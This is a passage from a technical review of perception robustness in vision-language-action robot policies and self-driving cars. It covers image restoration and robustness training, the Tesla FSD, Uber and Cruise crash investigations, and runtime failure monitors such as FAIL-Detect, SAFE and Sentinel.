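Another way to handle a faulty camera is to clean up its images before they reach the model. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate network between the camera and an unchanged VLA. This network was trained on pairs of clean and damaged frames to reproduce the clean one, while a second network scored how real its output looked. The cleanup adds 10 to 50 milliseconds per image. The table shows success rates, in percent, on ten of LIBERO's longer tasks.

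| Damage | π0.5 | π0.5 with restoration | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Random pixel noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 |

Restoration greatly improved π0.5's performance on images with black lines but made it worse under pixel noise, though the paper lists this drop as a recovery. The network probably smoothed away detail that π0.5 could still use. SmolVLA did worse with restoration in three of the six rows, including the one with clean images. On the Meta-World benchmark, restoration helped SmolVLA with every kind of damage but cut its success on clean images from 58 to 47 percent. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching restoration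 on only when the system detects damage, which would require a reliable detector.

SmolVLA uses a frozen VLM, and damaged images reduced its success rate by a much larger proportion than they reduced π0.5's. That fits the idea that frozen encoders are more fragile, but SmolVLA is also much smaller than π0.5 and failed more than half the time with clean images.

The recovery from the black square should be interpreted cautiously because the restorer trained on one successful run of each of the ten test tasks. The square removes the middle of the image, usually where the object is. The restorer can't recover those pixels, but it could fill the gap with what normally appears there. If a hand were behind the square, the restorer would probably fill in the usual tabletop. The encoder would then receive a clean image of a scene that doesn't exist, and a monitor that looks for unusual embeddings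 would be less likely to detect the error.

### Training policies to tolerate disturbance

Guo and colleagues instead train the policy to handle disturbances. Their method, also called RobustVLA, adds two penalties to ordinary training. The first penalizes the policy for giving different actions for clean and disturbed inputs, and an algorithm repeatedly selects the kind of disturbance that currently does the most harm. The second penalizes the policy's error on demonstrated actions that have been altered, within a small limit, in the direction that raises that error most. Across 17 disturbances on LIBERO, the method raised π0's average success rate from 62.6 to 76.6 percent, with almost no loss in undisturbed scenes.

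They also report that actions are more fragile than images. The test adds noise to the policy's output, so the arm moves slightly differently from the policy's command. With noise of 2.5 percent of the permitted range, π0's success rate fell to 52.4 percent, and at 5 percent it failed completely. But the percentages for images and movements aren't directly comparable, because pixel noise of 5 percent is barely visible, while a movement error of 5 percent at every step can add up to centimetres. None of the 17 disturbances moves the camera to a new position, the change that did the most harm in *LIBERO-Plus*.

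Encoder errors still matter despite this finding, because they reach the arm as wrong actions. A small constant offset in every movement left π0 with a 23.0 percent success rate, even though the policy kept receiving new images and could in principle have corrected the drift. An embedding shifted in one direction could plausibly bias every movement in the same way. Training on one kind of disturbance also helped with the other. Training only on disturbed inputs raised success under the constant offset to 37.0 percent, and training only on disturbed actions raised success with dead pixels from 20.8 to 40.8 percent.

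*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the two aims into successive training stages. The policy first trains on increasingly disturbed instructions and images, then on clean data to regain its precision. The next table compares the methods, in percent, at matched strengths of disturbance.

| Image change | π0 | with RobustVLA | with STRONG-VLA | OpenVLA | with RobustVLA | with STRONG-VLA |
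|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 69.5 | 93.3 | 31.0 | 38.1 | 69.3 |
| Pixel noise | 51.4 | 93.8 | 81.3 | 0.8 | 60.9 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 73.3 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 22.3 | 26.6 | 36.0 |
| Shift | 74.6 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 42.9 | 47.3 | 51.8 |

Each method does best against the disturbances its training emphasised. Xie and colleagues attribute RobustVLA's lead under pixel noise to the stronger noise in its training. On the kinds of image damage they held out of training, OpenVLA's average success rate was essentially unchanged, going from 68.56 to 68.63 percent. Robustness training therefore protects against changes its designers foresaw, which leaves out many of the changes that start silent failures.

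Such training may also make a policy ignore small changes that matter, as Jacobsen found with image classifiers. These tests wouldn't detect that, because none of the benchmarks includes a small change that looks like noise but calls for a different action, such as a fingertip at the edge of the frame.

### From simulated tables to people

Three of the studies also used real arms. Li and colleagues adapted π0.5 to a new camera position on a Franka arm, using one demonstration for each of five tasks, such as stacking blocks and closing a microwave door. They report consistent success but no trial counts. When they moved a block by hand while the arm was reaching for it, the arm changed course and grasped it, which shows that the control loop can correct an error when the images remain usable.

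Guo and colleagues tested policies on a Fairino FR5 arm after training them on 25 demonstrations per task. Every policy succeeded in all trials without disturbances. They then added a neon light and stray objects, disturbed the motor calibration, gave spoken instructions in dialect and added artificial noise to the images. In the task of picking up a bowl, π0 succeeded in 37.5 percent of disturbed trials and RobustVLA in 92.5 percent. With 100 demonstrations the figures were 65.0 and 95.0 percent, so more data narrowed the gap. When shadows changed the apparent depth of the scene, an arm without the robustness training sometimes drove straight down towards the table.

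Xie and colleagues ran 10 trials of each of two tasks on an AIRBOT arm under each disturbance. Successes rose from 29 to 42 out of 60 trials across the three kinds of image disturbance. With clean images, they fell from 18 to 16 out of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results confirm that the weakness exists outside simulators, but they provide little evidence of how often it would appear in a workplace. Researchers choose how strong each disturbance is, and that choice can determine the result. Under changed lighting, OpenVLA succeeded in 4.4 percent of trials in *LIBERO-Plus* and 64.4 percent in *RobustVLA*, although both used LIBERO tasks.

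A success rate is not enough to show that a robot arm is safe near people, because missing a cup and hitting someone's wrist each count as one failed trial. None of the five studies reports contact forces or how close an arm came to a person. The trial counts are also far too small to support safety claims. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

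A person working beside an arm may also bump into it. In simulation, Guo and colleagues pushed the arm with 200 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram load, for a few steps at a time. π0 completed 37.1 percent of its tasks, and robustness training raised that to only 40.8 percent. They did not run this test on the real arm because it could have damaged the robot.

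## Crash investigations and other records from the road

No public crash record found so far identifies a frozen pretrained vision encoder as the cause. Investigators seldom learn how a company trained its perception network, and the best-documented cases involve other designs. Those cases still show how perception errors have affected steering and braking in real cars, usually without a warning in time to help.

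### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

In March 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an engineering analysis of Tesla's FSD (EA26002). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The preliminary evaluation, which began in October 2024 after four crash reports, covered about 2.4 million vehicles from fewer model years.

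The case is based on nine crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was engaged. One killed a pedestrian in November 2023, and another injured someone.

The investigation centres on what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, then added this system, a runtime monitor designed to recognise when the cameras can't see well and alert the driver. If glare hides a stopped car and the driving network continues as if the lane were clear, the monitor's alert may be the driver's only warning.

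In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path."

Losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it are different faults. A memory of the vehicle's position and speed could have kept the car braking through the glare, but only if FSD had detected the vehicle a few seconds earlier. NHTSA doesn't say how many crashes were of each kind.

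The alleged defect is that the system gave no warning when it failed to detect the vehicle, so NHTSA could prove its case without establishing whether the vehicle was missing from the image or was lost in the encoder or a later part of the network. Even if glare had washed the vehicle out of the image, the monitor should have raised an alarm.

Tesla submitted its report of the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That could mean giving an earlier alert rather than preventing the crash, and the other six would presumably have happened anyway. When NHTSA opened the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Its concern covers both the original monitor and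 the updated one.

### Tesla's case for cameras

Most of Tesla's detailed defence is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for the whole of one response in the preliminary evaluation, so that response has no public version. Tesla's public position has two main parts.

The first is that better use of the cameras solves the problem. The document that closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla said that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The term presumably means that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, in which very bright areas can turn uniformly white. If so, the method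 could keep contrast that processing discards. It couldn't help where the sensor itself had saturated, or where dust or fog blocked the light.

The second claim is that radar makes driving less safe. In messages to Electrek, Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek disputes that, and reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk him out of removing radar.

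An extra sensor can't reduce the information available to an ideal planner, but a real planner can learn to rely on false radar returns and brake for bridges or road signs. Musk's claim could therefore be true of driving on average. It is weaker for the conditions in these nine crashes, where the cameras provided little useful information for radar to interfere with. Even an unreliable radar can add enough evidence to change the decision to braking, as in the earlier example of a pedestrian in glare.

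### The July 2026 information request

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 questions. They indicate what an outside investigator needs in order to judge a monitor.

NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has before FSD disengages. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all. For fog, smoke and glare, Tesla has to state the greatest distance at which each sensor can detect an object and the greatest at which it can classify one.

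NHTSA also asks about two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It wants to know how much data Tesla used to train and test them, how many examples showed fog, glare or dust, how often each version was right or wrong, and where Tesla set the alarm threshold. Tesla hasn't disclosed whether the monitor uses the same image features as the driving network. Sharing features would expose both to a common-cause failure.

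NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. Customer complaints push a company towards fewer alarms, because drivers notice needless slowdowns, while most missed warnings don't lead to a crash.

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants the studies behind that decision. It suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk for Tesla to compare with the system's actual abilities. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that describes FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

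The question that attracted the most attention is about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla gave it to NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation, and the agency now wants the test records and internal messages behind it. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects situations that cameras miss, but the document isn't public and Electrek is guessing from the title.

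For each crash, NHTSA requests the original video, an annotated version, and a rendering of the car's planned path with the relevant road users. Together these could narrow down the source of the fault. If a person can make out the lead vehicle in the original video but the annotations omit it, the fault is in perception. If the annotations include it and the planned path runs through it, the fault is in planning. If nobody can make it out in the video, the camera or the weather is the more likely cause. These materials would still not show whether a perception fault arose in the encoder or in the later layers that turn its output into detected objects. NHTSA does not ask in any of its 24 questions whether Tesla pretrained the encoder or froze it, although a full description of the software might include this.

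Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the questions. NHTSA agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the questions on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the details of each crash and the changes to reduce needless braking. The memo is the latest official document found in the case. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which covers a crash in mid-October, still describes the analysis as under way.

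### The 2018 Uber crash, second by second

Investigators have published far more about a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a safety operator at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

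The car had lidar and radar as well as cameras, and it detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, so visibility was not the main problem. Uber's software predicted an object's movement from both its class and its tracked positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new, with no known speed. The table follows the NTSB's timeline.

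| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Dropped the history after the class changed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Used the history, as the class was unchanged |
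| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between still and along the left lane | Dropped the history at every change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Dropped the history again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Used the new history |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Found steering around her impossible, began a one-second delay |
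| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Ended the delay, began to slow and sounded an alert |

Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right, and two or three of her positions would have been enough to estimate when she would reach the car's lane, but the software never kept them long enough. When it did have a short history, it predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it, because it treated vehicles and bicycles as following their lanes. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

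The software recognised a hazard 4.4 seconds after the first detection, and at about 45 miles per hour the car covered nearly 90 metres in that time. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. By the end of the delay, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation Uber's design called only for a gradual slowdown and an alert. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

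The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterward. She had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Uber's system passed labelled objects to its planner, while many newer systems pass embeddings. The crash still shows that an error can start after an object has been successfully detected. Each label was a normal output, and the system didn't flag the rapid changes between them. A planner that receives embeddings has no labels to switch between, but embedding drift between frames could have a similar effect if it disrupts a memory the planner relies on. The NTSB's report can't show how often that happens.

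Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. The company told investigators that when it replayed the recorded sensor data through the revised version, the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The replay is strong evidence that the sensor data contained enough information to brake earlier, though Uber ran the test itself and already knew what the software had to detect.

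### Cruise and the collision its car misread

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. It then dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's findings in January 2024 together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to that analysis, the taxi's software detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, after which Cruise had programmed the car to pull over out of traffic instead of staying put. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them, but after the impact it neither classified nor tracked her. The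 taxi made its final stop only when it detected a fault in the movement of its wheels.

Pulling over, usually a sensible response to a minor collision, was harmful here because the choice depended on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. The system needed a way to represent uncertainty about what was under the car, and a rule to stay still in that case. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash.

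Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. Anyone relying on those first reports would have counted the crash as an ordinary collision caused by another driver.

### What crash files leave out

US rules require companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, but the public versions of these reports often omit facts needed to determine the cause. For one fatal crash, Tesla confirmed from its own data that Autopilot or FSD was active and reported a speed of 104 miles per hour. It withheld the description of events, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Electrek reports that Tesla makes the same redactions in 99.9 percent of its crash reports.

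The missing software version matters most for research on encoders, because without it nobody outside the company can tell which network was controlling the car. Tesla first sent the shared encoder described earlier to customers in November 2026, so the nine crashes in EA26002 are not evidence about it. If a later crash report also omits the version, the public won't know whether the car was using the new encoder.

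On 30 September 2026, a Tesla Model X left a road in Naples, Florida, hit a traffic light pole and rolled over, killing a passenger. Tesla confirmed that Autopilot or FSD was engaged, but the cause is still undetermined. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* cautions that engagement alone doesn't show that the system was responsible. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from the same kind of redacted record.

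In other cases, it is unclear whether the driving system was even on. Two weeks after the Naples crash, a Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on. When Digital Trends covered the crash, nobody had confirmed his account from the car's data.

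Some crashes suggest the opposite kind of error, a false detection. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cars that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped. A false detection, perhaps caused by embedding drift, could have stopped them, but a mechanical fault or a driver's action could have done so too.

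Many crashes may never enter the files. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office wrote in a June 2026 letter that Tesla's automated reporting receives nothing if a crash destroys the equipment that transmits the car's data, so the most violent crashes may be among the most likely to be missing.

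Even complete crash records would exclude near misses. Suppose an encoder misses a stopped vehicle 1,000 times and the driver brakes in time in 990 of those cases, so the records contain ten crashes. If drivers become less attentive and brake in time in only 980, the number of crashes doubles although the encoder hasn't changed. A better encoder could also coincide with more crashes if people trusted it more. In 2025 Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla that a new function could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD and rely on it too heavily.

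An earlier NHTSA analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, shows how failures by the system and the driver combine. NHTSA counted 956 crashes, including 211 in which the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. It noted that such crashes are often severe when the situation is beyond the system's abilities and the driver isn't paying attention, because neither reacts. These figures can't give an error rate for perception because they don't include near misses.

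In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow the agency to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole. It did not ask for mileage in fog, glare or dust, so the rate in those conditions would remain unknown. To study the encoder, investigators would need the recorded frames from near misses and the exact network that processed them. They could then replay the frames, as Uber did, and use probes to check whether the embeddings still contained information about the vehicle that the car failed to brake for.

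## Tests of monitors meant to catch encoder failures

A runtime monitor has to detect a failure while the car or robot is still moving, without access to the correct answer. It can use the camera's raw images, the encoder's embeddings, the policy's internal state and planned actions, or a source outside the network, such as another sensor or model. Which encoder failures it can catch depends largely on which of these inputs it uses. Most published tests use robot arms and record task failures from any cause, so their detection rates aren't specific to encoder failures.

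### Monitors that read raw images

The simplest monitor counts the pixels at maximum brightness and raises an alarm if the count stays above a limit for several frames. The strongest simulated glare in Mammen and colleagues' test whitens up to 16 percent of a 1,600-by-900 image, so a limit of 10 percent would catch most such cases. It would miss a fallen branch, because a branch doesn't make the image brighter.

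A more general monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Engineers train the network on images from normal operation, measure its rebuilding error on other normal images, and set a threshold above nearly all of those errors. During operation, an error above the threshold suggests that the new frame is unlike the training images. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a system of this kind that Wong and colleagues built for robots that drive around and handle objects.

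The rebuilding error is usually an average over the whole image, so a small object barely affects it. It can also be high for harmless reasons, such as new graffiti on a wall. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) points out that an image can differ from the training data without making the policy fail. The main advantage of a monitor that reads raw images is that it doesn't inherit the encoder's blind spots. Tesla's degradation detection may read raw images too, but the company hasn't disclosed its input.

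### Distances between embeddings

Reading the embeddings takes little computation, because the encoder has already produced them. Engineers run the encoder on images from normal operation and store the embeddings. For each new frame, a nearest-neighbour monitor finds the k stored embeddings closest to that frame's embedding. It raises an alarm if the average distance to them is above a threshold.

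The Mahalanobis distance requires only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the stored embeddings:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

The covariance describes how much normal embeddings vary in each direction, and D measures distance from the mean relative to that variation. Suppose embeddings vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 4 in the first and 0.5 in the second. An embedding 2 units from the mean has a D of 0.5 if it lies along the first direction and 4 if it lies along the second.

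Conformal calibration sets the threshold with a known limit on false alarms. Engineers compute the scores of n normal frames that are not in the stored set, sort them from lowest to highest, and use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the false alarm limit. With 999 frames and α at 1 percent, this is the 990th score. A new normal frame then has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, if it comes from the same conditions as the calibration frames. The method does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

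A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per frame is far too high for driving. An encoder that runs 18 times a second processes 64,800 frames an hour, so the monitor would wrongly flag about 648 of them. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the flags would come in clusters. If each cluster lasts one second, the driver gets 36 false alarms an hour. If a real encoder failure occurs once in 100 hours and the monitor catches 90 percent of them, there would be about 4,000 false alarms for every correct one.

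To reduce this to one wrongly flagged frame in 100 hours, engineers would have to set α to about 1 in 6.5 million. The conformal rule then requires at least 100 hours of normal driving for calibration, and more in practice because neighbouring frames aren't independent. Lowering α also raises the alarm threshold, so the monitor would miss more failures. Requiring nine flagged frames in a row would remove brief false alarms, but it would delay real alarms by half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

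### When the unusual looks normal

An encoder can map an unusual image to an embedding typical of normal ones. This fault, known as feature collapse, is a form of erroneous agreement. If an image of a road with a pedestrian hidden in glare gets the same embedding as an image of an empty road, both are equally far from the stored embeddings, and no distance threshold can separate them.

Any monitor that reads only embeddings has a detection rate at most d above its false-alarm rate, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of normal and abnormal embeddings (see the theory section). If d is 0.1 and the monitor raises false alarms on 1 percent of normal frames, it can detect at most 11 percent of abnormal frames.

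A distance monitor can also miss information that the embedding contains. Suppose normal embeddings vary independently in 1,024 directions, and a pedestrian shifts the embedding by four standard deviations in one of them. A classifier trained on that direction would be wrong only 2.3 percent of the time. But the squared Mahalanobis distance sums over all 1,024 directions. For normal frames it averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so the 16 that the pedestrian adds is hard to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the monitor would flag only about 2.5 percent of the frames with a pedestrian. If a monitor raises no alarm, that therefore doesn't prove feature collapse.

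### FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues tested several embedding-based monitors in a system called FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. FAIL-Detect takes as input the encoder's features joined with the robot's state, such as joint positions. The encoders were trained together with the policies, so the results don't show how well the monitors would work with a frozen encoder.

The most consistent of the scores, logpZO, uses a network f trained to move observations from successful runs towards random noise. For a new observation O, the monitor computes

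Ẑ = O + f(O, 0)

and uses the squared length of Ẑ as the score. On familiar observations the network makes the move correctly, which keeps the score low. On unfamiliar ones it tends to miss, and the score rises. A simpler alternative compresses the features, groups those from training into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

FAIL-Detect's alarm threshold changes during the task, because a score that is normal while the arm is reaching may be abnormal while it is lifting. FAIL-Detect splits a set of successful runs into two groups and uses the first to calculate the average score at each moment. It then finds the largest deviation from that average in each run of the second group. The 95th percentile of these deviations sets the width of the permitted band around the average, so at most about 5 percent of successful runs should cause a false alarm. This is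 much stricter than allowing false alarms in 5 percent of frames. If a car maker treated each minute of driving as a run, it would still allow up to three false alarms an hour.

The tests included four simulated tasks, in which the camera sometimes jumped 10 centimetres upwards partway through. A real two-armed robot also had to fold a towel and clean up a spill, sometimes with a crumpled towel or one in a new colour. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The best monitoring score in each setting averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a builder has to choose one score before knowing which will work best.

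A balanced accuracy of 76 percent could mean that the monitor catches 57 percent of failures and raises false alarms on 5 percent of successful runs. If one run in ten fails, that gives about six correct alarms and four or five false ones per 100 runs. It could also mean that the monitor catches 76 percent of failures and raises false alarms on 24 percent of successful runs, which would give about eight correct alarms and 22 false ones.

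False alarms were worst in changed scenes, where monitors are most needed. On the real robot, most monitors calibrated in ordinary scenes did worse in changed ones, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating in the new scene helped, but it requires successful runs there, which aren't available when the scene is unexpected. Xu and colleagues argue that some of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so those alarms may have been justified.

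The alarms also often came when the failure was already visible, for example as a part slipped from the gripper or a hammer fell between two arms. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from continuing but can't prevent the drop. Xu and colleagues also report that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the visual features. Such a monitor may detect the result of an encoder error but largely miss the error itself.

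### SAFE and the policy's internal state

*SAFE* (2025) reads a later point in the system, the last layer of the VLA before it produces an action. The developers record successful and failed runs on several tasks and reduce the layer's output at each step to one vector, e_t. A small network g then learns to give high scores to vectors from failed runs. In one version, the failure score adds up over the run:

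s_t = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), for τ = 1 to t,

where σ squeezes each value to between 0 and 1. Another version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. A conformal band like FAIL-Detect's sets the threshold. The calculation takes less than a millisecond per step.

The developers tested the monitor with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST in simulation, and with π0-FAST on a real Franka arm. The table gives the AUROC, as for the driving models earlier. Here it measures how well the monitor's scores separate failed runs from successful ones, and random guessing again gives 50. The monitor was not trained on the "new" tasks.

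| Monitor | Simulation: familiar tasks | New tasks | Real arm: familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, adding up scores | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 82.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 58.7 |
| Nearest neighbours, by angle | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| Nearest neighbours, by distance | 80.9 | 69.6 | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 53.9 |
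| logpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| Highest uncertainty about an output token | 49.8 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 53.5 |

On familiar tasks in simulation, plain distances did about as well as SAFE. SAFE did better on new tasks, but on the real arm its lead over nearest neighbours was about 4 points, smaller than the variation between ways of dividing the tasks. The distances also had an advantage over most distance monitors because they used stored failures as well as successes. The uncertainty of the policy's own output was poor at detecting failures, as it was for several of the driving models.

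AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the detection rate at an acceptable level of false alarms. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor that raises false alarms on 5 percent of successful runs would catch about 29 percent of failures at an AUROC of 78, and about 13 percent at 64.2. The real scores may not follow this pattern, but the calculation shows that a monitor with an AUROC of 78 can still miss most failures.

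SAFE's false-alarm rate on new tasks was also higher than its calibration was supposed to allow in three of the five combinations of model and test. Its developers explain that scores from new tasks may follow a different distribution from those used to set the threshold. An unusual road scene would break the guarantee in the same way.

People watched recordings of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over, and SAFE often raised its alarm before then. With π0-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40 percent of the failures after only the first step. The arm had hardly moved by that point, so SAFE's score must have reflected the scene, the instruction or the starting position. This is promising for catching encoder failures, but the monitor may only have learned that some tasks are harder than others.

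*SAFE* also describes how a run's length can reveal its outcome in such tests. In the LIBERO simulator, successful runs end early and failed ones continue to the time limit, so a monitor that measured only elapsed time would get a perfect score. To prevent this, the developers compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

### Sentinel and the spread of actions

Many robot policies plan several movements ahead and choose partly at random among reasonable plans. STAC, the first component of Agia and colleagues' monitor Sentinel, checks whether successive plans agree. At each planning step, it samples a batch of plans from the policy. Once the robot has carried out the first few movements, STAC samples a new batch and compares it with the previous one over the period that both cover. It adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold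 set from the totals of successful runs.

STAC detects erratic behaviour, such as an arm that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, but not a policy that is consistently wrong. If an encoder outputs the embedding of an empty road in every frame when there is a pedestrian ahead, the plans will agree perfectly as the car continues towards the pedestrian. Many silent failures may be like this.

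Sentinel's second component is meant for such cases. A VLM gets the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and decides whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because a robot that isn't making progress seldom needs urgent help. A car at 50 km/h would travel 194 metres in 14 seconds.

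Agia and colleagues report that the two components together detected over 97 percent of failures in simulation and on real robots. The policies tested were diffusion policies, which produce actions by removing noise in steps. The pair caught 18 percent more failures than either component alone. A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that always raises an alarm detects every failure. Sentinel stops the robot if either component raises an alarm, so a false alarm from either one is enough to stop it. If each component wrongly flagged 5 percent of successful runs, the pair could flag up to 10 percent.

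Other teams got weaker results from STAC without the VLM. Xu and colleagues found that it usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended. Sampling 256 plans also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, so they left STAC out of their tests on real robots. In the *SAFE* comparison, with ten plans per step, STAC had an AUROC of 85.3 on new tasks with π0-FAST but only 47.9 with π0, no better than guessing. It doesn't work with OpenVLA, which plans one movement at a time, so there is nothing to compare.

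*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes the same distinction between erratic policies and policies that make no progress. The VLM is the more relevant component for encoder failures, although it uses the same camera images as the policy and may share some of the encoder's weaknesses.

### Checking the camera against the robot's body

A robot's joint sensors measure where its arm is, and the camera usually shows the arm too, so a monitor can check whether the two agree. *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (Singh, Pooranakumaran and colleagues, 2026) presents an encoder that can do this. It combines patch tokens from a frozen vision transformer with joint positions, gripper opening, and the force and position of the hand. During training, the system hides one of three inputs (the image, the joint data or the hand data) and predicts its embedding from the other two. In operation,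 the monitor uses the prediction error as its score, and a large error suggests that the inputs don't belong together.

Singh and colleagues tested this on recordings from one type of arm, the UR5, by replacing the true robot state with a false one. The AUROC was 0.90 when the false state was outside the normal range and 0.69 when it came from another scene. By the same rough conversion as before, the monitor would catch 57 percent of the out-of-range states and 17 percent of those from another scene, with 5 percent false alarms.

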